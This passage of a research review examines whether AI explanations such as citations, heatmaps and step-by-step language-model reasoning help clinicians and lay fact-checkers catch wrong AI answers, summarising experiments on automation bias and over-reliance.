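When CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. Their overall accuracy still rose by 12 percentage points because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. They would have scored higher, at 87.5%, if they had always deferred to CORA. A team that was good at catching CORA's errors would have beaten that figure.

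The physicians did not defer blindly to CORA. When their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's in 64.3% of cases (relative AI reliance). When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 64.6% of cases (relative self-reliance). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The researchers suspect that a passage about the right disease or drug made a wrong answer look well founded, even though the passage did not establish the answer.

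These numbers are small, and they don't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Nobody saw CORA's answer without citations, so the experiment can't show whether the citations made the physicians better or worse at catching errors.

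### How strongly wrong advice affects clinicians

Automation bias is large even among specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell less for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

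Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. Only half of the group's cases had an inserted error, so the effect on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

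Neither experiment compared advice with and without an explanation. They show how much room there is for explanations to help.

### Heatmaps and marked X-rays

The largest direct test of heatmaps is a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some AI predictions came from a normal model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions.

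| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was not a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2 points). The trial provides no good evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a useful one.

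This result is particularly disappointing because the fault was visible in the heatmaps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues had hoped doctors might treat such highlighting as a reason to ignore a prediction, but these clinicians mostly did not, perhaps because they didn't know what the highlighted areas meant.

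An experiment published in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation for diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. It included 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and most were still in training. About half saw boxes around the important parts of the X-ray, and the rest saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Each physician read eight cases, two of which came with wrong advice.

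When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, and those shown comparison images 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether or not it was right, which the researchers called "reliance without verification". The physicians did not rate boxes as significantly more useful, so asking physicians which explanation they prefer may not reveal how explanations affect their decisions.

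The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can only compare the two kinds. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons that partly fills this gap. The surgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap added, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

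### Written reasoning from language models

Results for written explanations initially look better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

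The group shown step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than the group shown only a diagnosis. The second comparison is the important one for judging explanations, but its confidence interval was wide (0.3 to 14.2 points), and the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

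Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Their own figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to this:

| What the radiologists saw | How often they adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% or 80.0% (for the first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

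Where there are two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. Part of the advantage for those who saw the reasoning came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

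That restricted analysis leaves out many of the cases in which the format could have mattered, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in different formats, so the three groups did not have the same errors to catch. The experiment is fairly good evidence that radiologists do better with step-by-step output, but not that the reasoning helps them catch mistakes.

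More worryingly, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Experiments on fact-checking

The experiments closest to fact-checking used lay people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia and had made them hard to check on purpose.

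| What the workers saw | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT judged correctly | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, with the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, with no verdict | 73% | 56% |

Overall, workers were about equally accurate with ChatGPT's explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%). But when ChatGPT was wrong, those who read its explanation did worse than if they had guessed. Showing workers arguments for both sides largely solved this problem, but it also led to more mistakes on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. Whether ChatGPT was right or wrong, workers were not significantly more accurate with these arguments than with the passages alone.

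Workers who recognized that an explanation was wrong often did so because it contradicted itself. In one example, ChatGPT labeled a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that supported the claim.

Si and colleagues never showed a verdict without an explanation, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the verdict and the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers with and without explanations. In this experiment, 308 US adults answered factual questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the model's answer from 78.2% to 82.8% when the answer was wrong and from 67.2% to 78.2% when it was right.

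Links to sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. When people received both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers rose to 76.9%. Si and colleagues found the same pattern, with workers catching fewer of ChatGPT's errors when they saw its explanation with the passages.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026), a newer study, does not repeat the warning about over-reliance. It tested 208 lay people, who each saw eight claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or say that more research was needed. The explanation gave reasons for the verdict, gave reasons for the AI's uncertainty, or only restated the verdict and score.

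| Explanation | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict and score | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. Explanations neither made people more gullible nor helped them catch errors, and people who had one read less of the evidence. In the team's earlier interviews, professional fact-checkers had asked to see reasons for uncertainty. Some participants in this test found those reasons confusing, though the wording may be at fault rather than the idea.

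The task may also partly explain the milder result. Asking for more research is an easy way to reject a doubtful verdict, but a doctor with a patient waiting may not have that option.

None of these three experiments recruited clinicians or focused on health claims. Doctors should find it easier to spot a bad argument about medicine than crowdworkers do about an unfamiliar topic, but the results for radiologists and dermatologists show that expert knowledge provides only partial protection.

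### Whether explanations persuade people regardless of quality

On the most pessimistic reading, an explanation makes any answer more convincing. If so, adding steps to a reasoning path about aspirin would make doctors accept more of the checker's verdicts, both right and wrong. A longer, more polished path would do more harm when the verdict was wrong, and the safest design might be to show the evidence without an argument.

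The boxes on X-rays fit this reading, as do the explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Si and colleagues also found that workers spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the difference.

But people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when they can see a fault in its explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some explanations of wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The CORA physicians nearly always kept a right answer when they thought the citations didn't support CORA's wrong one.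 However, agreement between a clinician's reasons and the AI's seems to have little influence on trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the correlation between the two was only 0.087.

Explanations often persuade people of wrong answers, but mainly when the explanation gives no obvious sign that something is wrong.

### Whether it depends on the cost of checking

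Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier, and otherwise people ignore it or accept the answer. Fok and Weld's maze is the ideal case, because following a line through it takes far less time than finding a route.

If this account is right, a reasoning path will help when a doctor can quickly check each step against something other than the AI's own claims. Showing a guideline's sentence on the screen, with the patients' ages next to it, should help. Giving only the title of a 60-page guideline should help much less. A step that the model answered from memory should not help at all, because the doctor would have to look up the answer to check it.

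The evidence on access to sources fits this account well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people had to follow links to other websites, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the documents were one click away on the same screen, and all but three of the 208 people opened at least one. In the first study, people who followed a link took about twice as long over a question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). When the model was wrong, they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't follow one. They may have been more careful to begin with, but the difference is in the direction the account predicts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also cites research in which automation bias grew as checking became more complex.

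Explanations can save a lot of time, though not always by making checking easier. In Si and colleagues' study, workers took 1.0 minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanation, 2.5 minutes with the passages and 2.7 minutes with both. Those who had only the explanation saved time largely by trusting it. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians spent 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with comparison images, and their faster decisions were no better when the advice was wrong.

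More time does not guarantee better checking. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the time workers took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.10). In Goh and colleagues' trial of treatment decisions, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. A hospital would have to decide whether the improvement was worth the extra time.

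An explanation's length matters less than what the reader has to do with it. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and lists of five diagnoses averaged 209, yet radiologists adopted far more wrong diagnoses from the lists. One possible reason is that radiologists had only one argument to check in the step-by-step explanations, but had to compare five diagnoses in the lists. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, trusted the most detailed explanation most but found it more mentally demanding. A simpler display let them check individual lesions but didn't help them judge the reasoning that led to the overall stage.

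The CORA experiment is the main difficulty for the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. Its passages were on the screen with relevant sentences highlighted, and physicians had to rate every one, so reading them took little effort. Many physicians still abandoned right answers. Reading a passage about the right disease takes seconds, but deciding whether it rules out the other possible answers may take as much knowledge as answering the original question. The idea still holds if "checking" means establishing that the evidence is sufficient, not just relevant.

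A reasoning path would probably be much better at exposing a bad step than a missing one, because finding what is missing could take a fresh search. In Si and colleagues' study, 80.4% of ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict when the retrieved passages contained all the evidence needed, compared with 67.6% when they did not. Workers who relied on those passages or explanations were also less accurate when evidence was missing.

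### Whether the explanations were just poor

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested bad ones. Heatmaps show a location without a reason, and the ChatGPT explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. On this view, a faithful and medically sound reasoning path would help clinicians catch wrong answers, even though these explanations did not.

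Poor-quality explanations account for only some of the results. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial revealed the biased model's fault but barely helped clinicians. In the chest X-ray experiment, three radiologists made the boxes and comparison images, yet when the advice was wrong, physicians were still wrong about three-quarters of the time.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for clinicians to catch. The arguments for them may be more coherent, and the self-contradictions that alerted many of the workers in Si and colleagues' study are likely to become rarer. Clinicians would also see errors less often and could get out of the habit of looking for them.

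Asking for "better" explanations of wrong answers is also a problem, because no explanation can soundly justify a wrong answer. Doctors need explanations that are visibly weak when the answer is wrong. If a system wrongly concludes that aspirin is safe, for example, its reasoning path might show that evidence on serious harms is missing. A fluent paragraph about fever would be a worse explanation, even if every word were true, because it would not show that gap.

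The CORA researchers propose an experiment that could help decide between these readings. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that truly support them, passages merely on the same topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all. If explanations persuade regardless of quality, passages merely on the same topic should raise acceptance of wrong answers as much as any others. If acceptance depends on how hard the explanation is to check, physicians should catch more errors when the mismatch is easy to see. As the researchers point out, a wrong answer cannot have passages that truly support it, so the experiment would have to omit that combination or use invented evidence.
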